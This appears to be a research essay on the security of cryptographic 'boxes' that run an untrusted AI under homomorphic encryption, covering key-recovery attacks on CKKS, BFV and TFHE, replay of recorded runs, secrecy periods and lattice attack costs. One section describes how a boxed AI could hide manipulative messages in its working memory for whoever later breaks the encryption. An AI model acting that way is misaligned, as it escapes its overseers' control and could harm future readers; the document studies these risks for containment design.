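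Using a separate key pair for each run increases the work needed to read all of them. If every key is equally hard to break, reading 1,000 unrelated runs takes 1,000 times as much work as reading one. This adds about 10 bits to the security level of the whole collection but nothing to that of a single run. If all the runs used the same program, the attacker can recover it by breaking any one of the keys.

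### Replaying the run

No operation in an evaluation uses the secret key, so anyone with the stored ciphertexts can repeat the whole evaluation thirty years later. *Making CKKS More Secure*, an article by the developers of the open-source library OpenFHE, makes the general point that adversaries can compute the results of homomorphic computations on their own from public key material.

Replaying a whole run requires only the encrypted program, any encrypted inputs the operators added later, the evaluation key and the public procedure. Even if the operators erased a rejected output a minute after the check, the replay would produce it again, along with the encrypted verdict. Some evaluation software adds its own random numbers, so the recomputed ciphertexts differ from the originals but still decrypt to the same values.

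Someone with the secret key can repeat the computation faster by running the decrypted program directly. If homomorphic encryption slows a program by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, repeating a one-year encrypted run this way would take between nine hours and half a minute.

The smallest dangerous recording is therefore the encrypted program and its inputs. For a one-gigabyte program, a year of traces from one sensor is more than a million times larger than a copy of the ciphertexts trimmed to the leading bits. Operators gain little by destroying the traces if they keep the encrypted program for another run, because everything the traces could reveal about the computation can be derived from what they kept. Destroying the traces helps only against someone who has no other access to the ciphertexts.

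### Bootstrapping and circular security

Long computations depend on bootstrapping, Gentry's technique for refreshing a noisy ciphertext by decrypting it under encryption. Decryption is a short calculation, a subtraction and a rounding, which the machine can perform using an encrypted secret key. The sum from the first toy example was a = (51, 31), b = 35. To refresh it, the machine computes 35 − 51·3 − 31·7 with the key entries 3 and 7 encrypted, which gives an encryption of 49. It then rounds, still under encryption, which removes the old error and gives a new encryption of the message 3. The new ciphertext also has an error, but its size depends only on the refreshing procedure, so the machine can repeat the process indefinitely.

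TFHE, a scheme that usually refreshes the ciphertext after every logic gate, uses two secrets, s and s′, each encrypted under the other. Cheon, Choe and colleagues describe the four steps of the refresh in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*. The machine first rounds the ciphertext's numbers to a smaller modulus. It then rotates a polynomial by an encrypted amount, using encryptions of the entries of s under s′, to move the rounded message to a known position. It extracts the message there as a ciphertext under s′. Finally, it converts this back to a ciphertext under s with a switching key, which contains s′ encrypted under s.

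The definition of semantic security does not cover such cycles. In the game that defines it, the adversary chooses the messages, and an adversary who does not know the secret key cannot choose it as a message. A scheme can be semantically secure and still fail completely when it encrypts its own secret key. For example, any LWE scheme can be modified so that encryption first uses the public key to check whether the message is the secret key and, if so, outputs it in the clear. The modified scheme is still semantically secure because no efficient adversary could trigger this rule, but creating an evaluation key would trigger it and expose the secret key.

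For real schemes, part of this worry can be resolved. Subtracting 16 from the first entry of a in the encryption of zero a = (10, 25), b = 15 gives a = (58, 25). Decrypting now yields 15 − 29 = −14, or 50 modulo 64, which rounds to 48 and means 3, the first entry of the secret. Anyone can make this ciphertext from the public key without knowing s, so publishing it reveals nothing new. But evaluation keys usually also contain encrypted products of the key's entries, or two keys that encrypt each other, and this method doesn't show that those are safe to publish. The assumption that they are is called circular security, and nobody has derived it from LWE for the schemes in common use.

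A break could therefore defeat this assumption while LWE itself remained hard. A box that had published an evaluation key would then be readable, although ordinary encrypted messages would stay safe. Operators can avoid the assumption by encrypting each secret key only under the next key in a chain that never loops back. They must then fix the number of refreshes in advance and provide new key material for each link, which is a heavy burden for a run of a billion steps.

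### Keys that leak through decrypted results

Some attacks find the secret key from results that the key holder has decrypted and released, without any progress on LWE. They work immediately, but they also affect old recordings, because if a result leaks the key, everything recorded under that key becomes readable.

The clearest case is CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that is popular for machine learning. To save work, CKKS treats the encryption error as ordinary imprecision instead of separating it from the message, so decryption returns m + e. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, pointed out that anyone who sees both the ciphertext and the decrypted result can subtract the result from the ciphertext and get ⟨a,s⟩ exactly.

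Suppose the toy scheme released its results before rounding. The ciphertext a = (10, 25), b = 31 would decrypt to 18, and a = (41, 6), b = 4 would decrypt to 31. Subtracting gives

10x + 25y = 13 and 41x + 6y = 37 mod 64,

with no errors left, and the only solution is (3, 7). In the ring version that CKKS uses, one ciphertext contains as many equations as the key has coefficients, so a single result can be enough.

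Li and Micciancio tested this against the main open-source implementations, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. They had each library compute typical functions, such as the variance of 32,768 numbers, and made 100 attempts per setting. The attack found the key in nearly every setting, usually in seconds. It failed in some runs with extreme settings, where rounding in the output made the equations inexact, although a slower lattice method should in theory work there. The libraries had no bug, and CKKS met the standard definition of semantic security. That definition does not let the adversary see decrypted results, so Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one, IND-CPA^D, that lets the adversary see them.

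They also claimed that exact schemes, where decryption removes the error, were immune. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) recounts that cryptographers believed this until recently. In 2024, Cheon and colleagues showed that the claim holds only if wrong decryptions are practically impossible, which many fast implementations do not ensure.

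Their attack on OpenFHE's default version of BFV, an exact scheme for whole numbers, repeatedly doubles an encryption of zero by adding it to itself. In the toy scheme, a = (10, 25), b = 14 encrypts zero with an error of 1. Four doublings multiply everything by 16 and give a = (32, 16), b = 32, which decrypts to 32 − 16 = 16, or the message 1. The error has moved into the position of the message, where decryption reveals it. With OpenFHE's typical setting, the attack needed 44 doublings. The library allowed them because it estimated the error as if the added ciphertexts were independent, so their errors would partly cancel. Once the attacker knows the error, they can again find the key by solving linear equations.

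The attack on TFHE-rs, a TFHE library from the company Zama, uses bootstrapping operations that fail by chance. Bootstrapping rounds the ciphertext, and anyone can calculate the rounding errors. A failure usually means that the errors at positions where the key has a 1 added up to an unusually large total. Over many failures, the errors therefore average above zero at those positions and about zero where the key has a 0, which lets the attacker tell the bits apart. In a simulation with the default settings, fewer than 256 failures revealed all 722 bits of the key. Real failures occur about once in 2^40 bootstrapping operations with those settings, too rarely for the team to collect them on ordinary computers. The team therefore ran the actual attack with settings that had the same nominal security but failed 1 per cent of the time, and recovered 597 of 600 key bits.

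Other attacks require a malicious evaluating server, which can alter ciphertexts and observe whether the client's decryption fails. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a survey, describes one such attack on TFHE and an older, related scheme, FHEW. Bian, Choe and colleagues attacked CKKS the same way in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (October 2026), using only a yes-or-no answer to each query. Each query tests a guess about the key, and the client accepts the result only if the guess is right.

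| Attack | What the attacker needs | Decrypted results per key |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Micciancio, CKKS | A ciphertext and its unrounded result | One can be enough |
| Cheon and colleagues, BFV in OpenFHE | Choice of the computation, and its result | One, sometimes a few |
| Cheon and colleagues, TFHE-rs defaults | Choice of the computation, and its results | Up to about 2^48, of which 256 are wrong |
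| *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption*, TFHE and FHEW | Altered ciphertexts and the client's reactions | 19,838 and 7,565 |
| Bian and colleagues, CKKS | Altered ciphertexts and yes-or-no answers | About 6,800 to 109,000, or 338 to 1,801 for keys with few nonzero entries |

### Fixes and their limits

The usual remedy for approximate schemes is noise flooding, which Li, Micciancio and colleagues developed into a general method in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*. The key holder adds enough fresh random noise to each result before releasing it to hide the encryption error. The amount needed depends on the number of results, because an attacker who gets the same result many times can average the noise away. *HE-OFT* (2026), a design for training models on encrypted data, uses noise eight times as large as the error of a fresh ciphertext,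 the value in its library's tests, and acknowledges that repeated queries could recover the key. Averaging 64 answers would reduce this noise to the size of the error it hides. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) therefore analyses flooding under a fixed budget of decryptions.

Exact schemes need parameters that make failures much rarer and error estimates that hold in the worst case as well as on average. Both slow the computation. HElib already used a worst-case estimate after encryption, so the doubling attack did not apply to it.

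Dividing the key among several custodians, so that none can decrypt alone, introduces another weakness. Each custodian adds noise to a partial decryption, and enough partial decryptions together give the result. In *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, Cho, Kim and Lee found an error in the security proof of a well-known design of this kind. Under certain conditions on the number of custodians, a group one short of the required number could separate the ciphertext's error from the remaining custodian's noise, because both were small whole numbers multiplied by known factors. With enough of these errors, the group could recover the whole key. A simple change to the factors repaired the proof, but this fix failed with the way current libraries add ciphertexts, so Cho and colleagues recommend refreshing the error at every addition.

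### A box that releases one bit and one output

The values a box releases depend only on the encrypted program and its data if the box uses an exact scheme, the machine follows the procedure, and both the verdict and the approved output decrypt correctly. Someone who knew the program and data could write down the same values without the key, so the values contain no information about the key.

The one-bit verdict is harmless even if one of those conditions fails. An attacker who could find the key using the released bit could also find it without that bit, by running the attack with a 0 and then with a 1 and checking each candidate key against the public key. The bit therefore at most halves the attacker's work, which lowers the security level by one bit. By the same argument, an output of k bits lowers it by at most k bits. That limit is small for a ten-bit answer but too large to be useful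 for a long document.

Long outputs are dangerous if the box uses CKKS and the operators publish the numbers as decrypted. An eavesdropper does not need to have captured the output's ciphertext, since replaying the run produces it. A single published result could then reveal the key and, with it, the AI's code. Operators who use CKKS would have to round the output or flood it with noise before publishing it, or keep it private.

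Accidental failures are a smaller concern. If each of a billion steps took a thousand gates, a run would need about 2^40 refreshes, and about one would fail at the default failure rate of TFHE-rs. The operators would want a lower rate anyway to keep the program correct, and Cheon and colleagues cite OpenFHE settings with failure rates as low as 2^−101. A visibly wrong verdict would give the attacker one hint, whereas the simulated attack used up to 256, and an outsider would rarely know that the verdict was wrong. The AI cannot arrange the doublings used in the BFV attack either, because the interpreter fixes the sequence of operations in advance.

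Someone who controls the machine has more options. The attack of Bian and colleagues needs hundreds or thousands of answers from the same key, and it gets only one if each key produces a single verdict. But if operators reused a key pair for thousands of runs and let outsiders see each verdict, they could lose the secret key. This is a good reason to generate new keys for every run.

But even with a single run, a person who controls the machine could replace the approved output after the check with ciphertexts that encrypt the entries of the secret key. Anyone can make such ciphertexts by the subtraction shown above. The 722-bit key in TFHE-rs would fit into an output of 91 bytes. The decrypted output would look like gibberish to the operators, and publishing it would reveal the key. They can prevent this by repeating the evaluation on an independent machine, with any random choices fixed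 beforehand, and decrypting only if the two final ciphertexts agree.

### Telling two programs apart

An attacker can break the encryption without recovering the key. Semantic security fails if an attacker can tell encryptions of two chosen programs apart slightly more often than chance. Cheon and colleagues describe such an attack on any scheme with occasional decryption failures. If each of n ciphertexts decrypts wrongly with probability p, the attacker can combine them into one decrypted bit and guess correctly with probability about 1/2 + np/2. With a million ciphertexts and p = 2^−40, the advantage is about one in two million. The attack also requires the operators to decrypt a computation of the attacker's choice, so it reveals practically nothing about a recorded box.

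A method that works on the ciphertexts alone would be far more serious. An eavesdropper could use it to confirm a suspicion, for instance that the box held a particular model whose code had leaked elsewhere, and also to recover an unknown program. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on the recorded program, so the eavesdropper can evaluate any yes-or-no question about it, such as whether its first bit is a 1 or whether its output passed the check. The result is an encrypted 0 or 1. If the method can tell these two apart, the eavesdropper learns the answer and can read the remaining bits of the program in the same way.

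The method need not be reliable, because the eavesdropper can add fresh encryptions of zero to make new ciphertexts of the same bit, run the method on each, and take a majority vote. If the method is right 51 per cent of the time, and its mistakes depend on the randomness in the ciphertext, the majority over 100,000 trials is almost always correct. A one-gigabyte program has 8 billion bits, so reading it this way would take 800 trillion trials. An eavesdropper who finds the secret key can skip these trials and also decrypt every other ciphertext under the same key.

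## How long the contents must stay secret

The secrecy period is the time after a run during which its contents must remain unreadable. Its length depends on what the box held, because someone who breaks the encryption forty years later can do harm only if the contents are still harmful then. For some contents, nobody can say when the period will end.

### What a reader could misuse

| Content | What a reader could do with it | When the secrecy period ends |
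|---|---|---|
| The AI's code, or the weights (learned numbers) of a neural network | Run the AI without a box | When people can defend themselves against that AI, or equally capable AIs are freely available |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Build a weapon or attack computers | When a defence is in use, or the knowledge is public |
| Messages written to influence a reader | Act on them, perhaps to someone else's harm | No clear end |
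| Private data given to the AI | Expose, defraud or blackmail people | Within years for passwords and card numbers, but not before the person's death for medical and genetic data |
| Outputs already released | Nothing new | On release |

A recording is an extra copy of the AI's code, and the operators can't guard or erase a stranger's recording as they can their own copy. This adds a risk even if running the AI is no worse than having its code exist, as Christiano argued of his box in the discussion under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He agreed there that just having the code "sitting around" was probably dangerous.

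How long technical knowledge must stay secret varies more. A software flaw stops mattering once users have installed a fix, which usually takes months or years. A method for making a pathogen stays dangerous until a vaccine or treatment reaches enough people, which may never happen. The operators decrypt only what passes the check, so they don't know what else the AI worked out and should assume it must stay secret for a long time.

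Private data is the easiest kind to limit, since the operators choose what to give the AI. DNA and medical histories stay sensitive for a lifetime, according to *Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL) Risk*, a guide to the threat from stored ciphertexts. DNA also reveals facts about a person's children, so it may need to stay secret after the person dies. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that nobody can replace a face or a fingerprint after a leak.

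An output needs no further secrecy once the operators have published it. If they decrypted it but kept it private, it must stay secret for as long as its subject is sensitive. A single secret key usually decrypts everything in a recording, so the encryption must protect the whole recording for as long as any item in it needs to stay secret.

### Messages to a future reader

A boxed AI could leave a message for someone who breaks the encryption decades later. It could write the message in its working memory without using the output channel, because anyone who replays the run with the secret key can see every intermediate value.

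The AI would have to suspect that it was in a box, expect someone to record the run and eventually read it, and care what happens after its shutdown. It could not check any of this from inside the box. But a few pages of text take almost no effort to write, so a small chance that someone reads them might be reason enough to write them.

Because of this possibility, Christiano's claim that the encrypted AI has "no computationally detectable effect" on the rest of the world holds only until someone can break the encryption, which may never happen. Before a break, nobody can tell an AI that writes such a letter from a program that only counts, or detect any difference in how the two affect outside events. After a break, events may depend on what the AI wrote.

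Christiano and his readers disagreed about how much harm a text could do. One reader suggested asking the AI for a textbook on building safe AI, and having each generation of researchers rewrite it for the next so that any fragile manipulation would get lost. Christiano answered that a book able to take over one reader's mind could make that reader write an equally destructive book for the next. Another reader doubted that words and diagrams, read slowly, could reliably take over anyone's mind. A third thought the greater danger was an appealing but flawed argument, such as a design for a safe AI that turns out to be unsafe. This seems the most realistic danger, because it only requires the reader to miss a mistake.

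A future reader would have some protection, because they would know where the text came from and could have software examine it first or delete it unread. But the AI could address many kinds of reader, including that software. A message aimed at one particular operator can't influence that person after they die, but a general argument can work on anyone, so there is no clear date when this kind of content no longer needs to stay secret.

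### Official secrecy periods

Governments also use both dates and events to decide how long state secrets stay classified. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, told US officials to choose a date or an event for declassification when they classify something. If they could not name an earlier one, the default was ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive matters. Officials could keep the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret for up to 75 years. The Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapon designs, sets no automatic end to their secrecy. US privacy rules protect medical records until 50 years after the patient's death, which can mean a century for a young patient.

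The code of an AI too dangerous to run in the open is more like a weapon design than an ordinary government file. A secrecy period of 50 to 75 years would therefore match official practice, although officials did not set these periods with AI in mind.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for deciding when to replace a cipher. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time must change ciphers well before large quantum computers exist. Let x be the secrecy period, y the time needed to migrate to a new cipher, and z the time until someone can break the old one. Data are at risk if

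x + y > z.

An organisation that takes y years to migrate keeps encrypting data with the old cipher until it finishes. The last of that data must stay secret for another x years, and an eavesdropper may already have stored it.

If a hospital needs 50 years of secrecy and takes ten years to migrate to a new cipher, its old cipher must hold for 60 years. Ten years is realistic, since MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as reporting that past changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives mainstream estimates of five to twenty years until a quantum computer can break today's public-key ciphers. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and others consider 2029 possible, while many experts expect the 2030s.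 If the hospital uses RSA, it is already too late to protect everything, and a quick migration only reduces the amount exposed.

### The dates for replacing RSA and elliptic curves

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's final plan for this migration, published in October 2026. After 2030, NIST will deprecate public-key methods that a quantum computer could break, and after 2035 it will disallow them. Data owners may keep using a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed method for the stated purpose (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

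The most sensitive US federal systems have earlier deadlines. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires them to use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Keys come first because of the threat from recordings. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* explains that someone with a recorded session can wait for a quantum computer, whereas a forger needs one on the day of the forgery. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to also prioritize systems with data that they expect to remain sensitive in 2030.

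Live Trading News compares the US dates with those of Britain, the European Union and the G7's financial experts. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* gives Australia's dates.

| Authority | Most sensitive systems | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| United States, civilian agencies | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | 2030 | 2035 for medium-risk uses |
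| G7 financial experts (advice only) | 2030 to 2032 | 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 | 2030 |

These dates may move earlier. According to Biometric Update, NIST announced on 3 December 2026 that it would publish a more aggressive timetable, but gave no new dates. US national security systems follow separate rules. New purchases for those systems must meet the National Security Agency's quantum-resistant standard from January 2027, according to Mondaq.

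Even an agency that meets its deadline can fail Mosca's test. If it finishes replacing RSA in 2035 and its last RSA-protected files need 25 years of secrecy, RSA would have to remain unbroken until 2060, later than any of the forecasts above. The deadlines limit how much an eavesdropper can collect, but they don't protect data that has already been collected.

### The inequality for a box

The operators of a box cannot re-encrypt a copy that belongs to someone else, so migration cannot rescue a recording. The time that counts in place of y is the length of the run, r, because the machine produces new ciphertexts until the run ends. Measured from the start of the run, the condition for safety is

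r + x < z.

With a two-year run and a 50-year secrecy period, the encryption must hold for 52 years. If the operators run the same AI repeatedly for ten years under one scheme, r is ten years, because the last run can produce new dangerous material. Moving to a new scheme halfway through protects whatever the AI computes for the first time after the change, but not the AI's code, which an eavesdropper could have recorded on the first day.

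The time z ends when someone with the recording has a working attack, even if the attack is unpublished. The operators may therefore not learn that they misjudged z until long after a stranger has read the contents.

### Why quantum forecasts do not date a break of LWE

Forecasts for quantum computers don't provide z, because they concern RSA and elliptic curves. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm in 1994 that breaks both, and all that is missing is a machine large enough to run it. Engineers can estimate how far they are from that goal by counting the qubits in existing machines and measuring their error rates, though their estimates differ widely.

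No efficient algorithm for breaking LWE is known, even for a quantum computer, and a mathematician might find one next year that works on an ordinary computer. LWE could therefore be broken before the first large quantum computer is built, or remain unbroken well after. The two dates are only slightly connected, because quantum computers can speed up parts of known attacks and might help researchers find new ones.

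Governments are moving towards the mathematics that a box uses. NIST's main replacement for key agreement, ML-KEM, rests on a structured version of LWE. This shows that official experts have confidence in this family of problems, but they don't say how long those problems will stay hard. Vought describes the new algorithms as "believed to be" secure enough against quantum computers and notes that future attacks might lead NIST to recommend different parameters.

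### The chance of a break within the period

Without a date, operators can at best estimate how likely a break is in any one year. If that chance is p every year, the encryption survives T years with probability (1 − p)^T, and the chance of a break within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If the encryption has a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, the probability that it lasts 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the chance of a break in that time is about 39 per cent. The following table gives the chance of a break for other values.

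| Yearly chance | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

Operators who want no more than a 5 per cent risk of a break over 50 years need the yearly risk to be about 0.1 per cent. The history of LWE is not enough to establish a figure that low. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, and nobody has published an efficient attack in the 21 years since. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 1 per cent throughout, the probability of seeing none by now would be about 81 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would still be about 34 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates, and it doesn't cover attacks that someone found and kept secret.

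The yearly chance of a break is unlikely to stay constant. It may fall as more people try to break the encryption and fail, or rise as AI systems get better at mathematics. If it is 1 per cent a year for the first ten years and 0.1 per cent a year for the next forty, the total over 50 years is 13 per cent. If it instead rises to 5 per cent a year after the first ten years, the total is 88 per cent. Anyone who sets a secrecy period of 50 years is mostly guessing, because they have no data about those years.

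If the contents never become harmless, any constant yearly chance of a break above zero makes it almost certain that the encryption will eventually be broken while they still need to be secret. At 1 per cent a year, a break becomes more likely than not after 69 years.

Some contents become harmless after a certain event, such as the arrival of a vaccine, so the risk depends on whether the encryption is broken before then. If the yearly chance of a break is p and the independent yearly chance of the event is g, the chance that the break comes first is about p/(p + g). When p is 1 per cent, this is about 20 per cent if g is 4 per cent, and 50 per cent if g is 1 per cent. Faster work on defences raises g, which reduces the risk from a recording even if nobody can improve its encryption any more.

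### Whether better defences will come first

An optimist could object that the two chances are not independent. Many able mathematicians have failed to break LWE, so perhaps only an AI far beyond today's will. By then, people would have far better defences and years of practice handling AIs stronger than the one in the recording. The decrypted program would be obsolete, and anyone who wanted a dangerous AI could find a better one elsewhere.

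This is a good argument for the AI's code if the break comes after several decades of steady progress, but a much weaker one if it comes early. An attack on LWE might need only one new idea, which a single researcher could have in 2031 without any general advance in AI or medicine. Once that researcher published it, anyone with a recording and enough computing power could use it, including people without any of the best defences.

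Whoever finds an attack may also keep it secret. *Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL) Risk* quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie as saying that storing messages for later decryption is central to signals intelligence and that NSA has "vast tape libraries" going back decades. Britain kept its wartime reading of German Enigma messages secret until the 1970s. An intelligence service that could read recorded boxes would have a similar reason to keep quiet, and others would not know they needed to prepare.

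If AI systems find the attack, they may do so before better defences are in place. An AI could become excellent at mathematics while hospitals, power companies and governments were still much as they are today. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for ciphers now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat, according to Biometric Update. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the quantum-resistant standards after reviewing research by Anthropic, one of these companies. People need years to install defences against an attack that an AI can produce in days. The migration away from RSA, for example, is planned to finish in 2035, 41 years after Shor's algorithm was published.

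Some kinds of content would remain harmful even with better AI. It might screen old messages for manipulation, but it cannot make a leaked medical history private again. Protection against a weapon design requires a specific defence that is already in use, and people may not develop one if the only description of the threat is inside an encrypted box.

Operators could reasonably count on progress to make the AI's code less dangerous after several decades, but not in the first ten years after a run, when the code is still close to the best available and few defences against it exist. If the chance of the encryption being broken is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a break in those ten years is about 10 per cent.

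## Security margins against gradual weakening

A recording can become easier to break without any dramatic discovery, because computers get cheaper and cryptographers keep improving known attacks. Better attacks lower the security level, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations in the best known attack, and cheaper computers make those operations less expensive. A scheme that starts at a higher level stays secure for longer, but the operators of a box have to choose their margin before the run.

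### From noisy equations to a short vector

The best known attacks on LWE turn the noisy equations into a problem of geometry. A lattice is a regular grid of points, consisting of all the whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The toy public key gave the equations 5x + 12y ≈ 34 and 20x + 9y ≈ 60 modulo 64. An attacker can build a lattice from them with five basis vectors:

(64, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 64, 0, 0, 0), (5, 20, 1, 0, 0), (12, 9, 0, 1, 0) and (34, 60, 0, 0, 1).

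The first two positions correspond to the two equations, and the vectors that contain a 64 account for the arithmetic modulo 64. Subtracting 3 times the third vector and 7 times the fourth from the last vector, then adding each of the first two once, gives (−1, 1, −3, −7, 1). This vector contains the two errors, the secret (3, 7) with its signs reversed, and a 1. It is short because the errors and the secret are small.

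With only two equations, the lattice contains other vectors as short as the one containing the secret. With a dozen equations, the lattice has 15 dimensions, and the vector containing the secret is at most about 10 units long. The shortest vector in a random lattice of the same density would be about 30 units long, so an attacker who finds the shortest vector has the secret. Cryptographers call this the primal attack. Pulles and Vié explain in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs* that the attacker can make the search easier by rescaling the secret's part of the vector to match the size of the errors.

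### The block size and its price

A computer can instantly find the shortest vector in a 15-dimensional lattice, but attacking a homomorphic scheme can involve a lattice with more than 100,000 dimensions. For lattices this large, attackers use lattice reduction, which gradually replaces the long basis vectors with shorter ones that generate the same lattice. The standard algorithm, BKZ, works on a block of β basis vectors at a time. It finds the shortest vector in the small lattice that the block defines, inserts it into the basis, and moves on to the next block. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take much longer to search.

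In a lattice with d dimensions and volume V, BKZ finds vectors of length about δ^d · V^(1/d), where

ln δ = [ln(β/17.08) + ln(πβ)/β] / (2(β − 1)).

As β grows, δ falls towards 1. For a scheme with N secret entries, small errors and a large modulus q, the primal attack succeeds once ln δ has fallen to about

ln δ ≈ ln q / (4N).

One large setting has N = 65,536 and a modulus of 1,747 bits, so ln q is 1,211 and ln δ must fall to about 0.0046. According to the first formula, that takes blocks of about 320 vectors.

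Sieving is the fastest method for blocks of more than about 60 vectors. A sieve starts with a huge collection of lattice vectors and repeatedly combines pairs to get shorter ones. The best known sieves need about 2^(0.292β) operations on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.265β) on a quantum computer, and later refinements lower the quantum constant to about 0.257. For β = 320, this is about 2^93 operations on an ordinary computer and between 2^82 and 2^85 on a quantum computer.

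These estimates cover a single search and count each step of the sieve as one operation. Cryptographers call this the Core-SVP model and use it as a cautious lower bound. In practice, BKZ repeats the search many times, and each step of the sieve takes many elementary operations. In a common older model, the steps add 16.4 bits and BKZ runs eight searches per dimension. The lattice in this example has about 131,000 dimensions, so the searches add another 20 bits, which brings the total to about 130 bits. These overheads make up more than a quarter of the security level, and better programming might reduce them without any new idea about lattices.

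However, the models do not account for memory requirements. A sieve with β = 320 would have to store roughly 2^66 vectors, which is more than 20 zettabytes (20 billion terabytes) at one byte per entry.

### What the Lattice Estimator computes

Designers usually do these calculations with the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program. The user enters N, q and the distributions of the secret and the errors. For each attack it covers, the program varies the block size, the number of equations and the number of secret entries to guess, and reports the combination that requires the least computation. The attack that requires the least computation overall determines the security level.

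The parameter tables that the field now relies on come from *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, who produced them with an August 2024 version of the program. They acknowledge that cryptographers have not agreed on a cost model and that the program leaves out some attacks that combine lattice reduction with guessing. They dropped the separate tables for quantum attackers from an earlier draft. Other researchers had estimated that quantum sieves would improve attacks only mildly, even on very optimistic assumptions about quantum memory and error correction.

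The program's default cost model, MATZOV, comes from a 2022 report. Cryptographers generally accept the report's lower estimate of the computation needed for sieving, but they disagree about whether its version of the dual attack works as well as claimed.

In a dual attack, the attacker looks for combinations of the equations in which the secret cancels. The same combination of the b values then contains only errors and is fairly small, whereas for random b values it could be anything from 0 to q − 1. One combination provides very little evidence, so the attacker adds up the evidence from a huge number of combinations for each guess at part of the secret, and keeps the guess with the best total. Estimates of the computation required treated the pieces of evidence as statistically independent. In 2023, critics showed that this assumption leads to contradictions in some cases. According to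 Bossuat and colleagues, nobody yet knows exactly which parameters the criticism applies to.

This dispute is less worrying for the operators of a box than it sounds. If the critics are right, the dual attack takes more computation than the program assumes, and the security estimates in the tables are conservative.

### Why homomorphic schemes need a large N

The modulus q has to leave room for the error, which grows with every multiplication. In Bossuat and colleagues' examples for the SEAL library, a 424-bit modulus allows 10 multiplications in a row and a 920-bit modulus allows 23, or about 40 bits for each. Bootstrapping needs even more room because it consists of many multiplications. In an OpenFHE example for CKKS, where the ciphertexts have a 1,511-bit modulus, bootstrapping once uses up 19 levels of multiplication and leaves 6 for the computation.

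A large modulus helps the attacker. The errors keep a standard deviation of about 3.2 however large q becomes, so a larger q makes the short vector containing the secret easier to distinguish from the rest of the lattice. By the formula ln δ ≈ ln q / (4N), doubling the number of bits in q doubles the ln δ at which the attack succeeds, so the attacker can use much smaller blocks in lattice reduction. The designer can bring ln δ back to its earlier value by doubling N.

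Bossuat and colleagues give the largest safe modulus q for each N. The figures below are the number of bits in q for secrets whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| N | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26 | – | – |
| 2,048 | 53 | 36 | 27 |
| 4,096 | 106 | 73 | 56 |
| 8,192 | 214 | 147 | 114 |
| 16,384 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
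| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

At N = 65,536, going from 128 to 256 bits of security requires shortening the modulus by almost half, to 929 bits. That is too short for the OpenFHE example, where the 19 levels of bootstrapping alone use about 1,100 bits.

The limits apply to the largest modulus in the scheme, usually the evaluation key's. In the OpenFHE example, the evaluation key has a 1,691-bit modulus. By the formulas above, the ciphertexts alone would have about 150 bits of security, but the evaluation key involves the same secret and reduces this to about 130. An eavesdropper who has recorded both will attack the evaluation key.

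These tables replaced those in the *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, which a community of researchers adopted in 2018. The older tables allowed 881 bits at N = 32,768 and the new ones allow 868, a difference of only about two bits of security. The same community's *Security Guidelines* page lists the 2024 tables as more up to date and mentions no newer set.

### Sparse secrets

The tables do not cover sparse secrets, in which most entries are zero. Many implementations use them because the work of bootstrapping grows with the number of nonzero entries. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) mentions schemes with only 64 nonzero entries out of 16,384.

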